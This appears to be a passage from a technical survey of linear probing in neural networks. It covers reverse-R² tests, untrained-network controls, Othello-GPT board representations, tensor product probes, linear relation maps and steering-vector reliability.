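The number of features needed grows with the square of R, which is finite only for properties that are smooth enough relative to the random functions. A property that can change sharply with a small change in the input, as the truth of a sentence can when one word changes, could require far more features than any network has. The result also guarantees only that good weights exist, and a researcher with limited data may not find them. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much the result matters for networks of ordinary width.

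### Three tests of the representation

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast two kinds of network that a linear probe can't tell apart. In a linear world model, the activation has the form

h = Wz + μ + e,

where z contains the features, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and e is a remainder uncorrelated with z. The variance of e is at most σ² times the variance of Wz. It follows that reverse R², the share of the activations' variance that the features predict linearly, is at least 1/(1 + σ²). If σ² is 0.1, for example, reverse R² is at least 0.91.

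The other kind is called a kernel machine. Its features are readable, but most of the variance in its activations comes from nonlinear functions of the input that are uncorrelated with those features. Reverse R² is then low even if forward R² is 1, as in the cat network with a large unrelated coordinate.

They propose three tests to distinguish them:

- Reverse R² against its ceiling. A set of r features can account for at most r directions, so reverse R² can't exceed the share of the variance in the r leading principal components. If those components hold 60% of the variance, a reverse R² of 0.3 is half of what is possible.
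- Spectral concentration. This rescales the r leading components to equal variance and then computes reverse R². The result is high if the features line up with the main directions of variation, however much variance those directions carry.
- Transfer across conditions. A probe trained under one set of conditions should still work under another, for instance on pictures drawn in a different style.

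A low score on these tests is evidence against a linear world model of the chosen features, but a high score doesn't prove that there is one.

They first tried the tests on a simulation in which they knew the right answer. Two features, drawn uniformly from a square, pass through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small neural network. In one version they left the network at its random starting weights. In the others they trained it to report the two features, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For networks 1,024 units wide, the results were:

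| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The forward R² of the random network was already close to 1 at a width of about 100. When plotted, the activations of the network trained with weight decay lay on a plane, while those of the random network formed a saddle, which curves in directions that the probe doesn't use. The parabola posed the same problem, but here the curve comes from random weights rather than from anything useful to the network.

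Weight decay pushes the features into directions with more variance because reading a feature from a low-variance direction takes large weights, which weight decay penalizes. Both trained networks output the features perfectly, but only one comes close to a linear world model.

The other two tests, transfer and spectral concentration, did less well in the simulation. Transfer separated random from trained networks only at small and moderate widths, and the random network's spectral concentration rose from 0.16 at the smallest width to 0.71 at the largest. Separating wide random networks from wide trained ones therefore depends mostly on reverse R².

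### Trained vision models

To test real models, Kutluozen and colleagues generated 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Wild West. Every scene contains four people and two animals, and the 12 features are the horizontal position and depth of each. The main model they tested is DINOv3, an image model that Meta trained without labels.

A linear probe on DINOv3 recovers the positions with a forward R² of 0.88, but the reverse R² is only 0.18, about a third of its ceiling. The positions are therefore easy to read but account for a fairly small part of the variation in the activations. Some of the remaining variation may come from other properties of the scene, since the people also differ in skin colour and facing direction, which the 12 features leave out. The low reverse R² rules out a linear world model of the positions, but not a linear world model of a longer list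 of features.

The trained DINOv3 looks better when compared with an untrained copy. The untrained copy has a reverse R² of 0.02, and its spectral concentration is 0.03, compared with 0.26 for the trained model. Its forward R² is also lower, so random features alone don't explain the trained model's score at this width. The size of that difference depends on how one trains the probe. The untrained copy scores 0.33 with a fixed penalty on the probe's weights and 0.66 with a penalty tuned to the data. The fixed penalty lowers its score because its activations vary much less than the trained model's. Anyone who uses an untrained network as a control should tune the penalty for both networks.

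Probes also transferred between styles better on the trained DINOv3 than on the untrained one. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe in one style and tested it in the other, the correlation between its predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. They consider this their strongest evidence that DINOv3 has learned something about position beyond a rich set of features. But the trained and untrained versions of CLIP, which learned from images with captions, transferred about equally well (0.34 and 0.31), and an untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than the trained one.

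Two other results show that a high forward R² can mean little on these scenes. An untrained ResNet-50 scored 0.95, slightly above the trained network's 0.93. A linear probe on the raw pixels scored 0.995, so the positions are harder to read linearly from DINOv3's activations than from the image.

On other datasets the reverse scores are much less consistent. In each cell, the first number is for the trained DINOv3 and the second for untrained copies:

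| Images | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon scenes, tuned penalty | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| CelebA, photographs of faces | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| dSprites, simple flat shapes | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes, one object in a room | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D, a robot arm with an object | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

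On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the untrained network looks far more like a linear world model than the trained one does. This is probably because properties such as colour and size account for most of the pixel variation in such simple images, and a random network that stays close to its input preserves that variation. Reverse R² computed on the raw pixels of 3D Shapes is 0.84.

The result also depends on how the labels are encoded. On 3D Shapes, the untrained network's reverse R² is 0.56 higher than the trained network's when angles are represented by a sine and a cosine, as in the table, but 0.08 lower when the possible values are numbered in order. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore warn against treating reverse R² as a measure of a model's quality. In the DINOv3 family, forward R² rises from 0.86 to 0.91 between the smallest and largest models tested, while reverse R² falls from 0.26 to 0.17,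 presumably because a larger model represents more things and any 12 of them make up a smaller share of the total.

### When an untrained network does as well

Alain and Bengio's digit network was an early sign that a probe can succeed on a network that hasn't been trained. In a more striking case, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) probed SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules by choosing a sequence of chemical reactions. Its activations have 256 entries, and the data covers 32,054 molecules.

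The results would have passed most of the checks in this section. A linear probe predicted drug-likeness, a standard score that combines several chemical properties, with an R² of 0.586 on held-out molecules. Probes for molecular size and the presence of halogens were nearly perfect. With shuffled labels, the classification probes performed at chance. The scores barely changed when no test molecule shared its core structure with a training molecule.

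The same probes scored 0.581 for drug-likeness on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Across all 11 properties, the largest gain from training the network was 0.036, and probes on the untrained network did marginally better on molecular size. This is because all these properties follow from the molecule's structure, which the network receives as input, and even a random network of this kind passes on enough of that structure for a linear probe to use.

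Training changed the network, since the trained version generates promising molecules and the untrained one can't. The probes didn't detect what had changed. A S and colleagues tried only one set of random weights, but another set would be unlikely to turn a gap of 0.005 into an important one.

Results for language are different. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) probed two language models for grammatical properties such as case, gender and tense, in 247 tasks across 42 languages. Their probes, small neural networks that performed similarly to linear ones, averaged 90.4% and 91.8% accuracy, and did significantly worse on randomly initialized models. A separate network, trained from scratch on each task using the letters of the sentence, averaged 85.0%.

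This result probably differs from that of the untrained network that nearly matched ELMo because the data are different. An untrained network makes it easy for a probe to memorize words, but memorizing couldn't help here because Acs and colleagues made sure that no target word appeared in both the training and test sets. Many of their words are also ambiguous, like "read", which can be present or past tense. A model has to use the rest of the sentence to get these right, and random weights are unlikely to combine words in the way a particular language requires.

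Training the same kind of probe on an untrained network therefore shows how much of the original probe's score to credit to training. If the two probes score equally well, the property is still linearly decodable from the trained network, and a later layer could still use it. But the score gives no reason to think that the network learned to represent the property, let alone to represent it along a direction.

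### What the three tests can miss

Reverse R² and spectral concentration measure variance, so a rare feature can have little effect on them even if the network represents it cleanly. In the drug-discovery data, only 0.3% of the molecules contain boron. If a network used one coordinate only for boron, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, that coordinate would have a variance of 0.003. A similar coordinate for a property found in half the molecules would have a variance of 0.25, more than 80 times as much. Boron would add almost nothing to reverse R², even though its representation would be perfectly linear.

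Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which also applies to features in superposition and to any feature stored in a direction with little variance. Curved representations also get low scores, for the same reasons as the parabola, however accurately they record the feature. A low score therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the feature. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest transfer tests and sparse autoencoders for finding rare and low-variance features, and methods that allow for curvature for finding curved ones.

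They also predict that when a model does badly on their tests, steering it with a probe's direction will work on inputs like those in the training data but be less reliable on new kinds of input or new combinations of features. They haven't tested this yet, and a test would require interventions.

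## The Othello model: one representation read by three kinds of probe

Researchers have run many interventions on a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. It is also the best-known case in which researchers changed their conclusion about whether a model's representation is linear. Linear probes did badly on this model in 2022, but linear probes trained with different labels succeeded in 2023. In 2026, researchers used a third kind of probe to find regularities among the successful probes' directions.

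### The game and the model

Two players, black and white, play Othello on a board of 64 squares that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, and the same disc can flip many times in a game.

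Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with eight layers and 512-entry activations on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, receives each game as a list of squares, such as D3 then E3, and learns to predict the next one. Its training data contains no description of the board, colours or rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorization can't explain this, because a version whose training data excluded every game starting with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary games.

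The position of every disc would help the model find legal moves, but it is hard to compute because a transformer with eight layers can't make 59 updates in sequence, as a simple program would by updating the board after each move.

### Black, white or empty

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Their linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, only slightly better than the 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7% on the trained model but only to about 25% on the untrained one.

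They also showed that the model uses the information the nonlinear probe reads. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. On average, the predicted and legal moves differed by 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game could reach.

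Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way". The conclusion was reasonable because the nonlinear probe had passed both a comparison with an untrained network and an intervention test. Nanda reports in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

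### Mine, yours or empty

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, noticed that some of the model's neurons were active on every other move. One neuron seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was to move, and the opposite colours when white was to move. In both cases, the disc on D1 belonged to the opponent and the disc on E2 to the current player. This suggested labelling discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move.

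Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the two sets of labels on the same model. These are the accuracies at each probe's best layer:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The relabelling matters because a disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is. Write o = 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t = 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when the product ot is 1 and white when it is −1:

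| Owner o | Turn t | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mine) | 1 (black) | black |
| −1 (yours) | 1 (black) | white |
| 1 (mine) | −1 (white) | white |
| −1 (yours) | −1 (white) | black |

This is the XOR pattern again. If the activation stores o and t along two directions and the four cases are equally common, the average activation is the same for black discs and white discs. By the theorem from *LEACE*, no linear probe can then distinguish them better than a constant guess. A nonlinear probe can read o and t and multiply them, which Nanda suspects the 2022 probe did.

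The explanation also predicts the linear probe's score. After n moves, 60 − n squares are empty, an average of 47% of the board over a game. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73% of the time, close to the observed 75%. The actual probe may do slightly better because the player who has just moved tends to have more discs, so knowing whose turn it is helps a little with colour.

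A model can make such a combination linearly readable for no obvious reason, as LLaMA-2-13B did with the XOR of speaker and negation. A few neurons that respond to both owner and turn would have done the same for colour in Othello-GPT. But Othello-GPT can find the legal moves from ownership alone, because they stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player.

### Evidence that ownership is what the model represents

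The interventions by Nanda and colleagues make the 99.6% accuracy much stronger evidence than it would be if they had only tried new labels until a linear probe succeeded. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added that square's "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. The predicted moves then had an average of 0.10 errors relative to the legal moves on the new board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without it. These vector additions worked about as well as gradient descent through a nonlinear probe. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found that linear interventions changed the predictions, but only at certain layers.

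The comparison with an untrained network is less helpful. Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% accuracy for probes on that network, but always answering "empty" would be right 47% of the time, so that baseline is probably faulty.

Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, provides a better one. Garg asked how accurately one could predict the board by knowing who placed each disc and when, without ever working out which discs had flipped. The answer was 80% for colour and 81% for ownership. In Garg's replication, the linear colour probe scored only 74%, below this floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear ownership probe scored 98.6%. The share of the possible improvement that it achieves is

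(score − floor) / (1 − floor),

or about 92%. Since the only thing missing from the floor is the flips, the activations must contain the result of computing them in a form that a linear probe can read.

### A probe can fail or succeed on the wrong concept

A linear probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong concept, and nonlinear probes can make this mistake harder to notice. The 2022 probe did badly on an untrained network because that network hadn't computed who owned each disc. This control showed that training had produced the features needed to work out the answer, but not whether the model or the probe had combined them.

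A linear probe can also succeed by tracking the wrong concept. Nanda trained separate probes for colour on black's turns and on white's turns. Each was nearly perfect on its own half of the data, and their directions were almost exact opposites. Someone who had collected only positions with black to move would have found a highly accurate "black disc" direction, and held-out positions of the same kind would have confirmed it. With white to move, the same probe would have classified most black discs as white. Like the probe fitted to half a circle, this one works only in a limited range. It fails outside that range because "black disc" and "disc of the player to move" coincide only on black's turns, not because the representation curves.

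In their survey, Lee and colleagues take the Othello case to show that whether a representation is linear depends crucially on the choice of feature. Under their formation clause, the same activations linearly represent ownership with an error below 1%, but represent colour linearly only if one tolerates an error of about 25%.

As with t² on the parabola, this flexibility lets a defender of the strong LRH answer any failed probe by proposing another concept. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest that what counts as natural may be "in the eye of the beholder". The choice seems less subjective in Othello, because the rules explain why ownership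 is the useful concept and evidence from the neurons suggested it before anyone trained the new probes. We rarely have a complete set of rules to check against when we study language models.

A correct account of the board representation doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. In the second half of the game, the model often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses simpler methods that don't need the full board, although changing the board representation still changes its late-game predictions. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58.

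A probe can also recover the board from a model that doesn't treat identical boards alike. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested an Othello model trained on real games. Their probe recovered the board well from the model's activations. But for most pairs of openings that led to the same board, the model predicted different sets of next moves, so its predictions must also have depended on the order of the moves.

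### Separating squares from colours

The successful linear probe has three directions for each of 64 squares, or 192 in all. It treats these as unrelated, although "E3 is mine" shares a square with "E3 is yours" and an owner with "D3 is mine". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) tried to build all 192 directions from shared parts.

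They used a method that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing structured information in neural networks. Each square s has a vector r_s, and each "colour" c, which here means mine, yours or empty, has a vector f_c. To bind a square to its colour, one takes the outer product r_s f_cᵀ, a matrix that contains every entry of r_s multiplied by every entry of f_c. The whole board is the sum of these matrices,

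B = r₁f_{y(1)}ᵀ + r₂f_{y(2)}ᵀ + … ,

where y(s) is the colour of square s. To read a square, one computes the score

r_sᵀ B f_c

for each colour and picks the highest.

For example, suppose a board has two squares, with square vectors r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1), and let the colour vectors be (1, 1) for mine, (1, −1) for yours and (−2, 0) for empty. If the first square is mine and the second is empty, B has the rows (1, 1) and (−2, 0). Multiplying by r₁ picks out the first row, whose products with the three colour vectors are 2, 0 and −2, so the answer is "mine". The second row gives −2, −2 and 4, so the answer is "empty". Adding r₁(f_yours − f_mine)ᵀ to B changes the first square to "yours" by turning the first row into (1, −1), and leaves the second row unchanged.

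The probe has to get B from the model's activation h, and it does so with a learned linear map M. Suppose that in the example h has four entries and M simply arranges them in two rows. Each score is then a weighted sum of the entries of h, with these weights:

| | Mine | Yours | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (−2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Square 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, −2, 0) |

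These are six ordinary probe directions, and a linear probe could learn each of them separately. The tensor product probe instead builds them from two square vectors, three colour vectors and M. The second row of the table repeats the pattern of the first in different coordinates, and this repetition is the shared structure.

### How much the factorization adds

On Othello-GPT, the tensor product probe reached 99% accuracy, the same as the linear probes. It represents each square with 52 numbers and each colour with two, and has 56,582 parameters, compared with 192 × 512 = 98,304 for the linear probes.

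Most of that reduction comes from removing a redundancy in the linear probes, not from the structure of the board. A choice among three colours needs only two directions per square, because adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change the probabilities. Linear probes without this redundancy would have 128 × 512 = 65,536 parameters, and the tensor product probe is only about 14% smaller.

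Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg also compared the tensor product probe with truncated singular value decomposition, a generic compression method that keeps only the main directions of variation among the 192 probe vectors. With about as many parameters as the tensor product probe, this method reached 85% accuracy, and it needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. The comparison favours the tensor product probe because they trained that probe to classify squares but compressed the linear probes after training. Training a linear probe with a limit on its number of independent directions would be a fairer test.

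They could also recover the linear probes from the tensor product probe's parameters, by computing the weights for each square and colour as in the table above. With 64 numbers per square, the recovered directions matched the separately trained linear probes almost perfectly. This is expected because a probe of this size can give each square its own coordinate, which makes it equivalent to the set of linear probes. With 56 numbers per square it cannot do this, yet the cosine similarities between the recovered and trained directions were still high.

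The best evidence of structure comes from the square vectors themselves. About 60% of their nearest neighbours belonged to squares that touch on the board, although the probe had no information about which squares are adjacent. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors. To test whether the game positions alone could produce this pattern, a control replaced the model's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each square and colour. Distance then explained only 24% of the variance, so the model's activations contribute something beyond the positions themselves.

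The new structure made no clear difference to interventions. The researchers changed a square's colour in B, as in the two-square example, and converted the change back into a vector to add to the activation. This brought the errors in the predicted moves close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once, but so did adding ordinary linear probe directions. They tuned the intervention strength separately for each test case, which may have hidden small differences between the methods.

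Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg don't claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or has separate subspaces for squares and colours. The parameters can't show whether it does, because the factorization isn't unique. One can change the square vectors and adjust M to compensate without affecting any score.

They suggest that linear directions in general may be projections of richer structures. Their results support this in a limited sense, by showing that a list of successful probes can leave out relationships among the features. But the richer structure here differs from the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters. The tensor product probe multiplies square vectors by colour vectors, both of which stay fixed after training, and its scores are still linear in h. It could therefore succeed on activations that fit the formula from Elhage and colleagues exactly, with one direction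 for each square and colour.

The probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the activations fit that formula, since the probe is a readout like any other linear probe. A more direct test would be to predict the activations from the board state, once with a separate vector for each combination of square and colour and once with vectors built from shared parts. If the second prediction were nearly as good as the first on new games, the shared structure would be in the model's activations as well as in the probes that read them.

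## Probes as approximations of how the model behaves

The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum, 2π√(L/g), is not exact for any real swing. Its error is below 1% for swings of up to 20 degrees to either side and about 18% for swings of 90 degrees. Someone building a clock needs to know how large the error is over the range of swings the clock will use. We can treat a linear probe in the same way, as an approximation of part of a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the whole linear representation hypothesis as "best viewed as a useful approximation that holds in some settings". *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes linear representations as approximations of the non-linear transformations in networks.

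### Label, computation and output

A linear function of the activations could approximate at least three different things:

- The label, which is the true answer about the input, such as whether a statement is true.
- The model's computation, which is the function F that turns an activation into a later activation or an output.
- The model's output, whether or not it is correct.

Researchers train an ordinary probe only to predict the label. Its predictions may also match the model's output, because a good model usually gives the correct answer, but the probe's training doesn't require it to match the model's computation.

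A probe can match both the label and the model's output without reading anything the model uses, and it can match the label without matching the output. In the network that stores a signal twice, h = (s, s), let s be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and suppose the next layer ignores the first coordinate and answers "true" whenever the second is positive. The probe (1, 0) matches both the label and the output on every input, but it reads only the first coordinate, which has no effect on the answer. Now suppose the next layer also has a fault that reverses its answer for statements about Spain. The probe's accuracy stays at 100%, but it no longer matches the output on those statements.

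### A first-order approximation of the computation

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximate the computation directly. Consider the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". By the middle layers, the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis", written s, contains various facts about the musician. The rest of the model turns s into o, the final activation from which it predicts "trumpet". Call this function F, so that o = F(s) with the rest of the prompt held fixed. F runs through many non-linear layers, but near any particular subject s₀ it has a first-order Taylor expansion:

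F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b

W is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that shows how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly. The term b is F(s₀) − Ws₀. Hernandez and colleagues computed W and b at eight example subjects for each relation, such as "plays the instrument", and averaged them. The method involves no training apart from a search over a few settings, such as which layer to take s from. Unlike a probe's weights, which are learned from labelled data, the map comes from the model's derivatives.

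They then measured faithfulness, which is how often the map and the full model predicted the same first token for new subjects. They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. For almost half of the relations, the map's prediction matched the model's for more than 60% of subjects. Faithfulness varied widely, as these examples show. The last column gives the success rate of an intervention based on the same map, explained below.

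| Relation | Same prediction as the model | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative of an adjective | 93% | 97% |
| Capital of a country | 84% | 94% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 78% | 90% |
| Occupation of a person | 44% | 58% |

The linear methods did worst on the relation between a company and its CEO. None agreed with the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named dozens of CEOs correctly. An ordinary probe that classifies companies by CEO could hardly be tested here, because nearly every company has a different CEO and the right answers for held-out companies would not appear in the training data.

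Hernandez and colleagues also compared their map with a linear regression trained on the same eight examples, and the regression did worse. This is only weak evidence about probes in general, since eight examples leave most of a regression's weights undetermined. The Jacobian provides far more information per example because it covers every direction in which s could change.

Even this approximation isn't quite a Taylor expansion, because the averaged slope W was too shallow and Hernandez and colleagues multiplied it by a constant to correct it. For four relations they checked, the real change in o between two subjects was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as W predicted. The constant was 2.25 for GPT-J, and it raised the average faithfulness from 43% to 59%. They connect the shallow slope to layer normalization, which rescales activations inside the model.

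A one-dimensional example shows how a tangent can underestimate the change between two subjects. Suppose the output is tanh(s), an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, and two subjects are at s = −1.5 and s = 1.5. The slope at each subject is 0.18, but the line joining the two points on the curve has a slope of 0.60, 3.3 times as steep. The tangent correctly describes small changes near one subject, but a map for a whole relation has to describe the change from one subject to another. Multiplying the slope by a constant therefore makes the map less accurate near each subject but more accurate over a wider range. Similarly, the best probe on the half circle had a steeper slope than the tangent.

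One of their experiments used prompts on which the label and the model's output usually differ. They took 11,891 prompts designed to make GPT-J give a wrong answer, for example by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then asking for the capital again. GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer in only 2% of cases. When they applied the relation's linear map to the activation at the last mention of "England", the map's top prediction was the true answer in 54%. With prompts that stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it, the figures were 3% for GPT-J and 63% for the map. On these prompts the map approximates the label fairly well and the output very poorly, even though its weights came from the model's own computation on ordinary prompts.

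### Linearity and frequency

Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the maps tended to be worst for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. They suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at one layer.

Merullo and colleagues found that the map also tends to be better when subjects and their objects appear together more often in the training data. They studied 25 factual relations in GPT-J and in two sizes of OLMo, a family of models with public training data. For each subject and object, such as France and Paris, they counted the stretches of training text that mention both. They measured a map's quality by how reliably it could be used to edit the model's answer. The correlation between quality and the logarithm of the average count was 0.82. Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time at an average count of about 1,100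 for GPT-J, 2,000 for OLMo-7B and 4,400 for OLMo-1B.

Whether a relation has a good linear map seems to depend more on how often the model has seen its facts than on how far training has progressed. Merullo and colleagues examined OLMo at several points during training to check whether common facts are simply the ones that a well-trained model has had time to learn. Relations whose pairs had already appeared often enough were likely to have good linear maps even after 41 billion tokens, an early stage in training on about 2 trillion.

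Both explanations could be right, since a relation with thousands of possible answers tends to have rarer pairs. The evidence is also correlational, and some relations below the threshold still have good maps. To show that frequency causes linearity, researchers would have to train models on data with altered counts. Merullo and colleagues suggest this as a future use of their results.

The finding is useful for the approximation view because it gives a reason to expect small errors in some places and large errors in others. It also means that researchers who use famous cities and capitals are testing linearity where it is most likely to hold.

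### What interventions add

If the linear map describes how the model gets from s to o, then inverting it should show how to change s to get a different answer. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, Hernandez and colleagues took o′, the final activation for a guitarist, and added

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to the activation for Miles Davis. They replaced the exact inverse with one that keeps only the directions in which W has a large effect, because small, noisy directions would otherwise dominate. On average, 81% of these edits succeeded.

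This rules out the problem with the probe (1, 0), since editing a coordinate that the model ignores would do nothing. But it doesn't show that the map is accurate. Edits succeeded more often than predictions matched for almost every relation, partly because the layer and the number of directions were chosen to make edits work best. The edits were also made 2.25 times as large as the corrected map prescribes, because they were found to need magnifying. An edit succeeds whenever "guitar" becomes more likely than "trumpet", so its direction has to be roughly right but its size can be well off.

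*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used interventions to compare two ways of finding a direction for truth. Marks and Tegmark wrote sets of simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded LLaMA-2's activations at the full stop, where earlier experiments had located information about the whole statement. One direction was the weight vector of a logistic regression, and the other was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, μ₁ − μ₀.

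They then tested both on statements of a different kind, about what Spanish words mean in English. The two had very similar accuracy as classifiers. For the intervention, they showed the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to label, and added the direction to the activations for the third statement to make a false one look true. They subtracted it to make a true one look false. In the results, 0 means that the intervention had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels real truths, or the reverse. Each cell gives the effect on false statements and then on true ones:

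| Statements used to find the direction | 13B, regression | 13B, averages | 70B, regression | 70B, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
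| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

The difference between averages had the larger effect in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The gap was wide in the 13-billion-parameter model and much narrower in the 70-billion-parameter one, where all three exceptions occurred.

Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that, according to its own probe, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one. In the earlier example with k = 3, the difference between averages is (2, 0), and the probe vector (1, −3) is scaled down to (0.2, −0.6). Both raise the probe's reading by exactly 2. If the model's later layers read truth with the same weights as the probe, adding either vector would have the same effect. But if a later layer reads only the first coordinate, its reading would change by 2 with the first vector and by 0.2 with the second. The gap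 in the 13B model thus suggests that its later layers don't read truth the way the logistic regression does. However, the scaled probe vector is also shorter, and a longer vector in the same direction might have worked better.

In another mismatch between accuracy and causal effect, adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements but weakened every intervention in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and don't explain it.

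The last row uses text that isn't factual and ends in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained on it are generally poor at detecting truth and do worse than chance on some sets of negated statements. Yet the difference between averages from this text had a strong effect in the 13B model. That effect was measured on the Spanish statements, for which truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, and the same probes classify those statements well. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a direction can steer truth without detecting it.

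### Why small pushes usually work

Suppose that we add a small multiple δ of a vector v to an activation h. By the same Taylor expansion,

F(h + δv) ≈ F(h) + δJv,

where J is the Jacobian at h. The output will change in proportion to δ for almost any smooth F and almost any v, provided that δ is small enough. A steering vector that works over a small range therefore shows that the output is sensitive to that direction at the activations tested. It doesn't show that the model represents a feature along v, because the output would also respond to a small step along the tangent of a curve.

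The intervention reading of the LRH makes the stronger claim that adding the same vector has a similar effect whatever the starting activation. This claim can be false even when every small push has a perfectly linear effect. Suppose the output is h₁c, where c is 1 in two thirds of contexts and −1 in the rest. Adding δ to h₁ raises the output by δ in the first group and lowers it by δ in the second. The output rises by δ/3 on average, so steering appears to work, even though it moves the output the wrong way in a third of contexts.

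Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found about that proportion in a real model. The study covers 36 behaviours of Llama 2-7B-Chat, mostly personality traits and attitudes that multiple-choice questions can test. For each behaviour, Braun took 250 questions, recorded the layer 13 activations with the answer that matched the behaviour and with the one that didn't, and used the average difference between them as the steering vector. On 500 new questions, the vectors increased the preference for the matching answer on average, but decreased it on about a third of questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

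Two measurements on the training data predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer: how well the activations for matching and non-matching answers separated along the steering vector, and how closely the differences for individual questions agreed in direction with their average. Braun divided the average length of the individual differences by the length of the steering vector and got about 2 for the easiest behaviours and above 4 for the hardest. If all the differences had the same length, this ratio would equal one divided by their average cosine with the vector, so the average cosine would be about 0.5 (60 degrees) for the easiest behaviours and below 0.25 (more than 75 degrees) for the hardest.

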